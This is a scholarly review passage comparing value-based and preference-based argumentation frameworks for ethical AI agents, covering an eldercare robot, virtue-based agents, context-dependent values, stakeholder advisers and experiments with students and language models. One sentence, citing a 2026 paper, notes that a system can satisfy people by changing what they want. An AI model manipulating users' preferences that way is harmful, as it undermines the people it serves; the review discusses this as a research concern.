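Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions in which people evaluate the options by each of several values, weigh the values against one another as far as they can, and then decide. A VAF has a similar design, in which labels connect arguments to values and an audience ranks the values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, however, criticise preferences over outcomes, such as Hal living or Carla losing a dose, whereas a PAF ranks arguments. The two rankings can differ. Someone who trusts one weather forecast more than another ranks the argument for rain above the argument for sunshine, and may still hope for sunshine. An order over outcomes also omits the arguments, so unlike a PAF it can't distinguish people who let Hal take the insulin because life matters most from people who let him take it because he will pay. Their paper doesn't reject PAFs, and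 it lists Amgoud and Cayrol's 1998 framework and Modgil's extension of Dung's model among the tools that could help machines reason about preferences. But their complaint that preferences come without reasons still applies to a PAF wherever its order blocks an attack.

Alignment researchers often treat preferences as if they were values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles. These figures probably overstate how common this is in the field as a whole, because Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, including the ones that established RLHF, and collected later papers that cite them. Methods based on preferences were therefore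 bound to dominate the sample. Some of the questions also called for judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

Defenders of preferences could answer that the problem is crude models of preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that satisfying the preferences people express at one moment isn't enough, partly because a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. But it points out that economists, political scientists and decision theorists already have formal models of changing, context-dependent and layered preferences. For example, a person may want to scroll through a website but wish they didn't want to.

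Edelman and colleagues consider several such repairs, including correcting for bias and excluding choices made under addiction. They object that each repair relies on a judgement from outside the preferences, such as which choices count as addicted or what it means to be fully informed. Without such a judgement, they write, someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. This is a strong objection to the claim that preferences are enough without values, but a weaker one to someone who uses preferences to record conclusions and accepts that the judgements must come from elsewhere.

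People's considered preferences may also be bad. *Position* (2026) calls for an objective floor that rules out many preferences people actually have, but leaves room above it for different trade-offs between legitimate values. Bench-Capon similarly requires every audience to rank fact first, which fixes part of the ranking for everyone and leaves the rest open. A designer could also impose a floor on a PAF by fixing some comparisons between arguments. But to decide which comparisons to fix when a new argument arrived, the designer would have to know what the floor was meant to protect.

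Naming a value isn't enough either. Edelman and colleagues criticize values written as plain text as much as they criticize preferences. Suppose an AI system is instructed to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which to do. People asked for their values may also reply with slogans such as "Family Values", which can express loyalty to a group as much as anything they care about.

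Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would include what a value is for, how it relates to other values and what would count as improving on it. One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview covers what people would attend to when choosing a response, such as whether the words were kind or supportive. Asking for preferences instead would divide people over whether to recommend the abortion, and asking for values in their own words might produce "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

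By this standard, the label "life" in a VAF is also thin. It has a rank, but no connection to other values and no account of what promotes it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions about whether an action really serves the value and whether the value is legitimate supply some of the missing structure. Edelman and colleagues describe their own alternative, thick models, as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

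## Artificial agents that reason with values or with preferences

Most designs for ethical agents combine a preference ordering with a partial account of values. We can compare these designs by what the agent ranks, who supplies the ranking, how the agent can justify its actions, and whether anyone has built or tested it. The design closest to using preferences alone is a robot that learns to rank actions from ethicists' verdicts.

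### A robot that learns from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed what they call a value-driven agent and used it to control a robot that helps an elderly patient. The robot can do six things: charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage the patient after they have been still too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or wait for a task. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the agent's decisions formally and adds a way of explaining them.

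The robot has seven duties. It should honour its commitments, stay ready for work, avoid harm to the patient, do the patient good, avoid leaving the patient without interaction, respect the patient's autonomy and prevent long periods of immobility. It decides in three steps:

1. It turns sensor data and other input into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has refused medicine.
2. A decision tree, which a program derived from an ethicist's examples, uses those facts to score every action on every duty. The scores run from −2 (violates it a lot) to 2 (satisfies it a lot).
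3. A learned principle compares the actions in pairs, and the robot sorts them and does the one at the top.

The principle is a list of clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for every duty. For actions a and b:

```
a is at least as good as b   if and only if   there is a clause u such that
score(a, d) − score(b, d) ≥ u(d)   for every duty d
```

The clauses come from pairs of actions on which ethicists agree. A learning program starts with the lowest possible minimums, under which any action counts as preferable to any other. It then raises them until the principle reproduces all of the ethicists' verdicts without contradicting any. The eldercare principle has ten clauses.

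In one situation, the robot has reminded the patient to take some medicine, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty here. The other four actions have these scores, with zero on the three duties not shown:

| Action | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
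| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning ranks above notifying because it intrudes less on the patient's autonomy and is otherwise equal. It ranks above waiting and charging under a clause that requires an advantage of at least one degree on avoiding harm and allows large losses on readiness, good and autonomy. The robot therefore warns the patient.

To explain this, Liao and colleagues give each action an argument that rests on the assumption that its scores are acceptable. When the principle ranks one action above another, the better action also produces an argument that attacks the worse action's assumption. No argument attacks the one for warning. If somebody asks why the robot didn't charge its battery, it can cite the warning's scores and the clause under which one degree of avoiding harm outweighs one degree of readiness, even with some loss of autonomy.

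In a PAF the order determines which attacks succeed, but here it creates them. Liao and colleagues prove that the accepted actions are exactly those that can come first in the robot's sorted list, so the arguments explain a choice without affecting it. Arguments matter more when the robot's perceptions conflict. If the sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and faulty, the robot rejects the report of a full charge. It still warns the patient, because the clause about harm applies as before.

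### Whether duties are values under another name

The duties resemble values in the ways that matter for giving reasons. They show what is at stake, apply across situations, and leave room for a critic to object that a warning doesn't reduce harm. One could build a VAF from the table by labelling warning and notifying "avoiding harm", waiting "doing good" and charging "readiness", and ranking the labels in that order. But this VAF couldn't choose between warning and notifying, which share a label.

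A bigger difference is that no fixed ranking of the duties reproduces the principle, because whether good outranks readiness depends on how much of each is at stake. For example, one action may do one degree more good than another but be worse on readiness, with no other differences between them. Under the ten clauses, the first action wins if it is one or two degrees behind on readiness and loses if it is four behind. If it is three behind, each action counts as at least as good as the other, and the robot has no ethical reason to choose one over the other.

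The duties are therefore values with amounts attached, and the robot ranks actions by all their scores together. A carer seems to need these amounts, although Bench-Capon and Atkinson warned against treating a value as a quantity. A trivial harm shouldn't override a large benefit just because avoiding harm comes first on a list.

The robot can name the duties at stake and the clause that settled the matter, but it cannot give a reason for the clause. If the patient asks why a small reduction in harm should override a refusal of medicine, the robot can say only that the clause fits the ethicists' verdicts. It cannot cite the relevant verdicts, because Liao and colleagues leave the link between clauses and training cases to future work. Like a bare order over arguments, the learned preference does not explain why one side should prevail.

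### Steps that promote or demote values

A different approach starts from the values, using Atkinson and Bench-Capon's diagrams of states and actions to generate the arguments. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, gives the full definition of such a diagram, which specifies the states, the agents, the actions available to each, the conditions for using them and the results. Where several agents act at once, a step stands for the combination of their choices. The value labels come from one extra function:

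```
δ(q, q′, v) ∈ {+, −, =}
```

A plus sign means that moving from state q to state q′ promotes the value v, a minus sign means that it demotes v, and an equals sign means that it does neither. Each plus gives an argument for the action, and each minus gives an argument against it.

The farmer with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds gives a small example. The boat holds the farmer and one other thing. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the dog eats the chicken or the chicken eats the seeds. Let progress mean getting more belongings to the far bank, and company mean being on the same bank as the dog. The first crossing then has these labels:

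| Farmer takes | Keeping the chicken | Keeping the seeds | Progress | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | = | − | + | = |
| Chicken | = | = | + | − |
| Seeds | − | = | + | − |

A farmer who ranks the seeds above company takes the chicken, the first step in solving the puzzle. A farmer with the opposite ranking takes the dog and loses the seeds.

After leaving the chicken on the far bank, the farmer returns and fetches the dog, which promotes progress without giving up company and leaves only the seeds to collect. The solution is to take the chicken back, swap it for the seeds and collect it last. But taking the chicken back demotes both progress and company, whereas taking the dog back demotes only progress and is no worse for the chicken or the seeds. So no ranking of these four values could make the farmer choose the chicken by comparing single steps. Taking the dog back only restores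 the previous position, so the farmer could repeat the same two crossings indefinitely.

The farmer can tell from the named values why each step is good or bad, but needs more than that to make a plan. An order over arguments could put the right move first, but whoever wrote the order would need to have solved the puzzle already. It is better to compare whole sequences of steps, as later versions of the scheme allow.

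### When a value requires breaking a rule

Designers often control agents by deleting steps from such a diagram. If the farmer must never leave the dog with the chicken, a program can remove every step that leaves them together, and a designer can then prove that the chicken is safe. Designers also commonly give the agent rules and penalize it for breaking them.

Both methods depend on the designer having foreseen every situation. Bench-Capon and Modgil, who gave the example of the bollards that kept the ambulance out of the park, want agents to treat rules as the philosopher R. M. Hare recommended. In Hare's view, wise people think hard about an important moral question once and then condense the answer into a simple principle for similar cases. The principle saves time, but someone in an unfamiliar situation may have to go back to the reasoning behind it. Bench-Capon and Modgil take this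 to mean that an agent in such a situation should apply a ranking of values directly, and break the rule if the values require it.

An agent that can break rules needs an acceptable ranking of values, and more than one ranking may be acceptable. Bench-Capon and Modgil return to the ant and the grasshopper and imagine that the ant has agreed to give the grasshopper food in return for its singing. Then the harvest fails, and there is enough food for only one of them. The ant can put justice first and starve to keep the agreement, or put its own life first and break it. They accept both rankings, but they rule out breaking the agreement when there is plenty of food.

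They quote Thomas Aquinas in defence of the ant that keeps its food. Aquinas held that someone in urgent need may take another's property if nothing else will help, and that this is not "properly speaking theft or robbery". They point out that the same passage would let the grasshopper steal from the ant. It would also support Hal in taking Carla's insulin, since nothing else would help him.

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest finding acceptable rankings of values in a society's legal decisions and stories. A program called AGATHA, for example, builds competing theories of a set of legal cases and looks for the ranking that explains them best. Fables are useful because they present clear values and sharp choices and were written to recommend a ranking.

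But stories from the same culture can conflict. Bench-Capon and Modgil use one diagram for both the fable and the biblical parable of the Prodigal Son, but the ant refuses to share its food and the father feeds the son who hasn't worked. The son's repentance could reconcile the two, but the diagram would then have to record earlier events. A more basic worry about taking a ranking from existing decisions is that a society's courts and stories can be unjust. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect rankings to differ between and within cultures and to change over time, but such variation doesn't give an agent grounds for rejecting the prevailing ranking.

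They advise against learning from large sets of cases because a rule learned that way is justified by the number of cases that fit it, and the cases that matter most for deciding when to break a rule are rare. This objection applies less to the eldercare robot. Its principle has to agree with every verdict in its training set, so a single exceptional case can change the principle, but the ethicists still have to think of that case beforehand.

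### What three kinds of agent can say in their defence

Bench-Capon's 2019 paper compares agents based on rules, consequences and virtues. He sets a modest standard, counting an agent as ethical if it behaves as an ethical person would. The moral theory is the designer's, and the agent needn't understand it.

A rule-based agent cannot choose actions its designer has forbidden. A consequence-based agent searches ahead like a chess program and picks the action with the best expected result. Bench-Capon found few agents based on virtues, so he proposes one that builds a VAF from a labelled diagram and ranks values in a way that avoids recognised vices. To identify the vices, he uses Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up to friendship, esteem and personal growth. Putting one's own higher need above someone else's more basic need is selfish, while putting their more basic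 need first is altruistic. Putting someone else's higher need above one's own more basic need is a sacrifice, which is admirable but not required.

The differences between the two kinds of agent show when something goes wrong. In Bench-Capon's example, an agent playing chess for a team can force a draw by repeating moves, or play on and lose if its opponent finds the best replies. The team needs a win. The agent takes the draw, the team fails, and the agent's teammates want to know why it didn't play on.

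- The rule-based agent can answer that it broke no rule, which Bench-Capon compares to the excuse of someone who avoids tax legally. If its designer merely removed the forbidden actions, it has no record of the rules either.
- The consequence-based agent can answer that it expected best play from its opponent, so a draw was the best available result. If its designer never considered team matches, the team's needs had no place in the calculation.
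- The virtue-based agent can list the arguments it accepted and rejected. A teammate could have supplied the argument that the team needed a win. If the agent repeated moves anyway, it must have ranked its own record above the good of the team, and its teammates can call that selfish.

Part of this advantage comes from the arguments and would remain without any values. A PAF could also include the teammate's argument and show that the agent had ranked it below the argument for a draw. The values and needs explain what is wrong with that ranking.

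Accepting arguments from outside also helps in situations the designer never imagined. In Bench-Capon's example, the grasshopper has a gun and argues that the ant will die if it refuses to give her food. An ant that relies on its original diagram refuses and gets shot, but one that can take in her argument can hand over the food. Accepting outside arguments also exposes the ant to bluffs and lies, so it needs a separate stage of reasoning about what to believe.

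Bench-Capon recommends rules for small, closed systems such as electronic auctions, consequences for large but well-defined problems, and virtues where the designer can't foresee what will happen. He admits that a virtue-based agent must make many more judgements about probability and risk, and may make them badly. His proposal is a design, which he illustrates with the fable. The implementations he cites for its reasoning method are tools that help people debate public policy, and a person rather than the program acts on the result.

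### Ranking whole cases

Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, ranks neither arguments nor values but cases, meaning descriptions of whole situations. The cases exclude one another, and the order may contain ties but must compare every pair. A conclusion Q follows provisionally from a premise P under this condition:

```
from P, presume Q   if and only if   some case satisfies both P and Q,
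                                     and no case satisfying P ranks above it
```

A driver's ranking might be, from highest to lowest, carrying on as normal, stopping abruptly when there is a risk of collision, and braking gently when there is also a car close behind. If the driver knows only that there is a risk of collision, the highest-ranked matching case is the second, so the driver should stop abruptly. If the driver also sees a car close behind, only the third case matches, so the driver should brake gently. Verheij represents values by adding one case in which the driver maximises speed and another in which the driver maximises safety. The higher-ranked of the two determines how the agent drives, and if they tie, either conclusion is available.

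Verheij also models a line of New York court decisions about which state's or country's law applies to an accident. From 1938 to 1959, the courts used the law of the place where the accident happened. In 1961, they made an exception for reasons of public policy. In 1963, in *Babcock v. Jackson*, the court applied New York law to a crash in Ontario involving two New Yorkers because the case had much stronger links to New York. Verheij's model has seven decisions, with *Babcock* ranked first and the other six tied. When restricted to the decisions made by a given year, the model reproduces the change. The old rule holds without exception in 1959, the rule and the exception are both available in 1961, and only the new rule follows from 1963 onward.

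The ranking records that *Babcock* prevailed, but the model omits the court's reason, which was that the accident happened in Ontario only by chance. Verheij represents the purposes of the two rules in a separate model, where the old rule promotes predictability and efficiency, and the new one protects the interests of the states concerned and keeps the result from depending on chance. But all ten cases in that model tie, so it doesn't rank them. A lawyer would need a ranking and the purposes to explain why the courts changed their minds, but neither model includes both.

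### From ranked values to ranked plans

An agent that ranks values still has to rank its plans, and each plan usually promotes several values. Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019), in *Practical reasoning using values*, discuss a policy-maker who wants to raise farmers' incomes. One plan is to modernise irrigation, which promotes economic development but requires the water to be clean already. The other is to subsidise fertiliser and then control its use. The subsidy promotes economic development and workers' well-being but pollutes the water, and the controls make the water clean again and promote environmental protection. The policy-maker ranks environmental protection above economic development and hasn't compared either with workers' well-being.

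Teze and colleagues offer several ways to compare the sets of values that two plans promote. One, which we can call the floor test, requires every value the better plan promotes to rank at least as high as some value the other promotes. Another, the matching test, requires the better plan to promote, for each value the other promotes, one that ranks at least as high. The two tests can disagree even when the policy-maker has ranked every value. If a ranks above b, b above c and c above d, the floor test favours a plan that promotes {b, c} over one that promotes {a, b, d}, because d ranks lowest, while the matching test favours {a, b, d}, because a ranks highest. The floor test penalises a plan for also promoting a minor value, which is hard to defend. Teze and colleagues also think the matching test is more reasonable for an agent that wants to promote as many good values as possible.

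The fertiliser plan beats the irrigation plan under the matching test. Teze and colleagues credit this result to the floor test, but that test can't apply while workers' well-being and economic development remain uncompared. Workers gain from the fertiliser plan, so it may well be the better one. But it also counts as protecting the environment because it cleans up pollution that it caused. This happens because Teze and colleagues list only the values an action promotes, not those it demotes. With the plus and minus labels of the transition diagrams, the subsidy would have a minus for the environment.

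The main addition is a tree of values that branches from general values to specific ones. The agent compares only values with the same parent, and each ranking also applies to the values below them. If the policy-maker ranks environmental protection above social well-being, and economic development is a kind of social well-being, then environmental protection also ranks above economic development. This reduces the number of comparisons and immediately ranks any newly added value. But it also commits the policy-maker to rankings they may not hold. For example, they could rank the environment above social well-being in general but the safety of farm workers above the appearance of a riverbank, and the tree can't represent that exception.

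### Several people with a say

All these designs assume a single ranking, but a care robot answers to a patient, a family, a doctor and a manufacturer, as well as the law. Beishui Liao, with Marija Slavkovik, Leendert van der Torre and others, designed an ethical adviser called Jiminy for such situations. It represents each stakeholder's moral views as a set of norms and builds arguments from them. When the stakeholders disagree about what the machine should do, it tries three remedies in turn:

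1. It examines how the stakeholders' existing arguments attack one another, since that alone may settle the matter.
2. It pools their norms, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone.
3. If the conflict remains, it applies rules that put one stakeholder above another in the given context.

Pooling could help if, for example, the doctor believes that missing a certain dose can cause a seizure, and the patient allows the robot to call for help if there is a risk of one. These support a call after a missed dose only when combined.

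Only the last remedy needs a ranking, and it ranks people rather than values. A rule that the doctor prevails on medical questions is easier to adopt because it does not require agreement about whether health outranks autonomy. However, it justifies the decision by appeal to authority. A patient who has lost the argument can learn that the doctor's view prevailed and under which rule, but not why doctors should have that power over someone who has refused treatment.

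### A sprinkler in the rain

The same person may also rank values differently as circumstances change. *CAVA*, a 2026 framework by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, is designed to handle this by making the ranking depend on context. Because values are abstract, CAVA connects each one to features that an agent can measure. An argument for an option is a chain that runs from the option's effect on a feature up through one or more values. Two arguments compete at the first value they share, and an argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it. Unlike in Dung's framework, other arguments cannot defend it.

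One example is a garden sprinkler with two values. Watering the garden promotes "functioning", and using no water promotes "conservation". Normally, functioning ranks higher, so the argument that switching on will water the garden defeats the argument that staying off will save water, and the sprinkler switches on.

When it rains, a new context overrides the default because it is more specific. The garden now gets watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and functioning no longer outranks conservation. Switching the sprinkler on is still defensible, since it leaves the garden watered, but keeping it off now serves both values and is the better choice.

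It seems unnecessary to change the ranking as well as the facts. A gardener who cares more about the plants than about the water bill would still leave the sprinkler off in the rain, because the plants get watered either way. But if we change only the facts, CAVA's definitions give a tie. The argument that switching on waters the garden still defeats the argument that staying off saves water, even though the garden also gets watered if the sprinkler stays off. Once the water-saving argument is defeated, nothing distinguishes the two options. A higher value therefore overrides a lower one even when both options serve the higher value equally well, and the modeller has to remember to suspend the ranking in every context where that would matter.

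CAVA's explanations are easy to follow because each links something measurable to a named value. The sprinkler could report that it stayed off because the rain was watering the garden and staying off saved water. McKinlay and colleagues leave a software version to future work.

### What researchers have built and tested

| Design | What it ranks | Who supplies the ranking | Defence it can offer | Evidence |
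|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-driven agent | Actions, by scores on duties | Ethicists, through verdicts on pairs of actions | The duties at stake and the deciding clause | An eldercare robot; proofs and worked examples for the explanations |
| Bench-Capon's virtue-based agent | Values or needs | The designer | The arguments it accepted and the ranking it used | A design, illustrated by a fable |
| Verheij's case models | Whole cases | The modeller | The best matching case | Worked examples from driving and law |
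| Teze and colleagues' planner | Values, and through them plans | The policy-maker | The values each plan promotes | A worked example about farm water |
| CAVA | Values and the states of features | The modeller, for each context | A chain from an outcome to a value | A worked example about a sprinkler |

The right-hand column contains limited evidence. A worked example can show that a definition gives a sensible answer in a case its designers chose, but the sprinkler example shows that a small change may overturn that answer. None of these examples tests whether patients, farmers or gardeners would find the agent's reasons convincing.

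In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner searched this literature systematically and selected 57 articles from 361 results in three digital libraries and 38 papers from two workshops. Few of the selected articles appeared in any single year before 2015, and 20 came from the two workshops. Much of the field is therefore recent.

Many of the articles use "value" without defining it. Those that do mostly agree that values are abstract principles that guide behaviour, and many refer to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten types of value, including security, power, benevolence and tradition. In Schwartz's theory the types are related, so that benevolence, for example, tends to conflict with power, while conformity fits well with security. Agents that use only a few of the ten can lose these relations, though Morgan and Wyner found two recent designs that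 keep all of them.

They also found it unclear whether many of the agents have goals. An agent might have a goal and accept a temporary setback to reach it, or it might only choose whatever suits its values at each step and happen to reach a good outcome. The farmer on the far bank needs a goal, because otherwise there would be no reason to take the chicken back.

Two features of the review limit its use in comparing values with preferences. Morgan and Wyner left out preference-based frameworks because these don't explicitly consider values, although they would include such frameworks in a wider review. The form they filled in for each article also had nine questions, on topics such as the definition of "value", the example scenarios and the framework's limitations, but none about whether anyone had tested the system with users.

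The eldercare robot would be well suited to a direct comparison. Researchers could train one version on the ethicists' verdicts and the scores on each duty, and another on the same verdicts without the duties, so that it had to learn from the robot's perceptions and actions alone. They could then test both versions in situations outside the training set, asking ethicists to judge the choices and patients to judge the explanations.

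## Tests with people and language models

So far, the verdicts on Hal and Carla have come from definitions. Bodanza and Freidin put the case to people in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*. They ran four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, none of whom had a background in logic or argumentation theory.

### The insulin case put to students

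In their version, a diabetic named Martina goes into Carla's house while Carla is out. The students read four arguments:

- A: Martina may use the insulin, because her life depends on it.
- B: She may not, because that infringes Carla's property.
- C: She may if she replaces the insulin after the emergency.
- D: She may, and she need not replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

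Bodanza and Freidin asked 64 students which values each argument promoted, which value mattered more, which arguments defeated which, and which ones won. A second experiment, with 62 students, repeated most of these questions. The table gives the results of the first experiment and then the second.

| Argument | Bench-Capon's label | Students who gave only that label | Students who accepted the argument |
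|---|---|---|---|
| A | life | 72%, 92% | 59%, 52% |
| B | property | 94%, 94% | 25%, 13% |
| C | property | 2%, 21% | 67%, 59% |
| D | life | 11%, 69% | 1%, 4% |

In Bench-Capon's framework, A and D are the two arguments that both audiences accept. Most students accepted A, but hardly any accepted D, even though nothing in the framework attacks it. In the first experiment, the most popular choice was A and C together (31%), followed by C alone (23%). Coleman also accepted A and C.

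The students seem to have thought that D already had an answer. In the second experiment, Bodanza and Freidin invited them to add any important argument that was missing. Nineteen wrote an argument or a comment, and 11 of these objected to D or said that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla might run out too and die, which is close to argument F above. The students had good reason to worry, because their version of the story doesn't say that Martina leaves enough for Carla.

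Participants also disagreed about which values the arguments promoted. In the first experiment, 38% thought C promoted only life, 31% thought it promoted both values and 30% thought it promoted neither. Those who chose life may have noticed that C helps Martina get the insulin. A VAF cannot represent this disagreement, just as it cannot represent the two doctors' disagreement about health.

Bodanza and Freidin built a separate VAF for each student from that student's own labels, ranking and reported defeats, and checked how often it predicted which arguments the student accepted. They compared the VAFs with Dung's framework, which used only the reported defeats, and with a simple rule that ignored defeats and picked the arguments promoting the student's preferred value. The VAFs were right about 70% of the time in both experiments. Dung's framework was right 66% of the time in the first experiment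 and 69% in the second, and the simple rule was right 72% and 63% of the time. The simple rule may have done worse in the second experiment because the students rated each value from 1 to 10 instead of comparing the two directly.

None of these figures is impressive. If they count each argument separately, as they seem to, someone who guessed that every student would accept A and C and reject B and D would have scored 75% in the first experiment and about 74% in the second. That guess requires knowing the group's answers in advance, so it isn't a rival theory, but its score suggests that the values and defeats added little.

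### Evidence obtained illegally

The third experiment is more informative because it has only two arguments, and most of its 56 participants read them as intended:

- Convict: X should be convicted, because the evidence shows that X was responsible.
- Illegal: investigators obtained the evidence illegally, so nobody can use it to convict X.

Most students agreed that Illegal attacks Convict (70%), that Convict promotes the value of evidence (84%) and that Illegal promotes the legality of the process (71%). Only 18% thought that Convict attacks Illegal.

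Since nothing attacks Illegal, every audience in a VAF accepts it. But 45% of the students accepted only Convict, 27% only Illegal and 14% both.

This experiment also bears on the choice between reductions. Nine students labelled the arguments as expected and ranked evidence above legality. For them, Illegal's attack on Convict is critical and one-way. A reduction that drops the attack predicts that they accept both arguments, and one student did. A reduction that reverses it predicts that they accept only Convict, and the other eight did. A reduction that drops only mutual attacks keeps this one and predicts that they accept only Illegal, which none did.

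Bodanza and Freidin conclude that two arguments remain in conflict even when the attack between them fails, and suggest modelling this as a reversed attack. They report that this hypothesis held for 85% of the 27 students who labelled the arguments as expected and ranked evidence at least as high as legality, whereas the VAF prediction held for 22%. The comparison favours their hypothesis, because they counted every student who accepted at most one argument as a success for it, but counted a success for the VAF only when it predicted the right argument. If a student ranks the values equally, dropping the failed attack and reversing it both predict that the student will accept Illegal alone. Five such students did, but nine accepted Convict alone. When both are scored the same way, reversing the attack correctly predicts the choices of 13 of the 27 students, and dropping it correctly predicts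 those of 6.

Treating the attack as mutual would fit 22 of the 27, partly because it allows either argument when the values tie. Kaci thinks of all conflicts as mutual, but here that contradicts what most of the students said about the direction of the attack.

The fourth experiment gave 74 students a chain of three arguments about a trial, in two versions. In one version, the first argument was for acquittal, the second countered it with further evidence of guilt, and the third was that this evidence was illegal. The other version swapped guilt and innocence. The third argument is acceptable to every audience in a VAF, but only about 39% of students accepted it. Among those who ranked evidence above legality, two-thirds did not accept it.

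Bodanza and Freidin also report that no student chose exactly the set of arguments that a VAF predicts. This is weaker evidence against VAFs than it seems. A VAF predicts two arguments in every case here, but the percentages for the three arguments add up to little more than 100, so most students must have named only one. People who name the winner of a debate may not be listing every argument they would accept.

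About a fifth of the students ranked evidence and legality differently in the two versions, with a slight tendency to favour whichever value helped the accused. Their rankings changed when a different side benefited, although a ranking of values is supposed to carry over from one case to the next.

### Describing people and advising them

A VAF can be a theory of how people reason or of how they should reason. The experiments are evidence against VAFs as a theory of how people do reason, at least for these students and stories. Bodanza and Freidin don't think the results refute VAFs as a theory of how people should reason, since people also make mistakes in logic and nobody revises logic to match those mistakes.

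The numbers support that, but the case of Convict and Illegal casts doubt on dropping attacks even as advice. Someone who accepts both arguments holds that X should be convicted on evidence that nobody can use to convict X, so the eight students who rejected Illegal were more consistent than the framework. Carla's property claim could still be accepted as a reason for Martina to apologise, but Illegal has no such milder reading, because its claim is that the evidence cannot be used.

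The usefulness of objective acceptance for persuasion depends on a prediction about listeners, and that prediction failed for D and for Illegal. Bodanza and Freidin conclude instead that an argument for a value people already prefer is more likely to persuade them.

The experiments don't show whether values work better than unexplained preferences. The students ranked values but never ranked the arguments directly, so there is no PAF to compare with each student's VAF.

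### Following a stated preference

In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) tested whether people follow a stated preference. They recruited participants online. Of the 366 who started, 161 passed a short English test and finished. Each person read one of eight short texts, in which two speakers contradicted each other about the weather, politics, a used car or a romantic relationship.

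Four of the texts gave a reason to trust the second speaker more. The other four added an argument that challenged either this preference or the second speaker's claim. Under the formal system behind the experiment, a reader should side with the second speaker in the first four texts and stay undecided in the other four.

| Topic | Sided with the second speaker when the preference stood | Undecided after the challenge |
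|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

Seven of the eight results fit the theory reasonably well, though each rests on only about 20 readers. The exception is the romance text with the added challenge, where 48% of readers sided with the first speaker. Cerutti and colleagues attribute such differences to what people already know about a subject. One reader, for example, stayed undecided about the weather because "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate."

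The results for the other romance text suggest that it is risky to infer preferences from verdicts. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the second speaker was more trustworthy. The median was 6 or 6.5 for the other three topics but 2 for romance. Yet 69% of the romance readers sided with the second speaker, so most of them probably had some other reason. Every text in the experiment also stated a preference, so we can't tell how many readers would have sided with the second speaker without one.

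Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman, in *On natural language generation of formal argumentation*, later called the results of such preliminary studies inconclusive. Other experiments have examined attacks without preferences. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), for example, tested how people judge sets of arguments with different patterns of attack. According to Bodanza and Freidin, one finding about attacks has been replicated: people accept an argument again once something defeats its attacker, but less strongly than if it had never been attacked.

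### Language models that use a preference order

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, come close to running a PAF with a language model. Their system answers factual questions from passages that it finds on the web:

1. Each passage becomes an argument.
2. A language model marks which pairs of passages contradict each other.
3. A second model scores each passage's credibility, and in each contradictory pair the more credible passage attacks the other.
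4. A program computes the grounded extension.
5. The language model answers the question after seeing all the passages, their scores and the list of accepted ones.

In this report's terms, each contradiction is a mutual attack, and the credibility order removes the attack from the less credible passage. The main difference from a PAF is that equally credible passages don't attack each other, so the system can accept both even when they contradict each other.

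In one case, a language model was asked whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. The headline of an article described a burn, but the text said that vomiting had caused the tear. The text scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. The model answered yes when given only the passages, but correctly answered no with the framework's help.

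The overall gain was small. On one of three sets of questions, with ten passages for each question, Han and colleagues compared what the model did with different information:

| Information given with the passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 78.2% |
| Credibility scores | 78.5% |
| List of accepted passages | 76.7% |
| Both | 80.3% |

The list of winners made the model slightly worse when given alone and helped only when given with the scores behind it. That fits the idea that a ranking is more useful with its grounds, but differences of two or three points are weak evidence. The order excluded nothing in 73% of these questions, and in 82% and 94% of those in the other two sets. On those two sets, the system did worse than the model given only the passages, except when Han and colleagues used the system only for questions where the order excluded something.

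Some systems use numbers instead of a preference order. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) has a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a numerical strength. Users can change the numbers or add arguments, and the system then revises its answer. This makes its answers easy to challenge, but not necessarily more accurate. When Han and colleagues used the underlying method to predict the outcomes of debates, it was right 65 to 66% of the time, compared with 74% when they asked the model directly.

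*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 language models could do the formal reasoning themselves, using 1,440 problems in ASPIC+ and a program to check the answers. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82% of the problems. It solved 93% of those that used the last-link principle and 72% of those that used the weakest-link principle, although the two groups contained different problems.

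In one task, which resembles the inverse problem that Zaninotto and colleagues studied, the model has to add preferences that produce a requested set of verdicts. Under weakest link, these problems all required a preference between premises, and 31 of the 42 combinations of model and settings solved at most 2 out of 60. The best solved 27%. Training a small model on problems of all kinds raised its overall score from 20% to 53%, but it still solved none of these.

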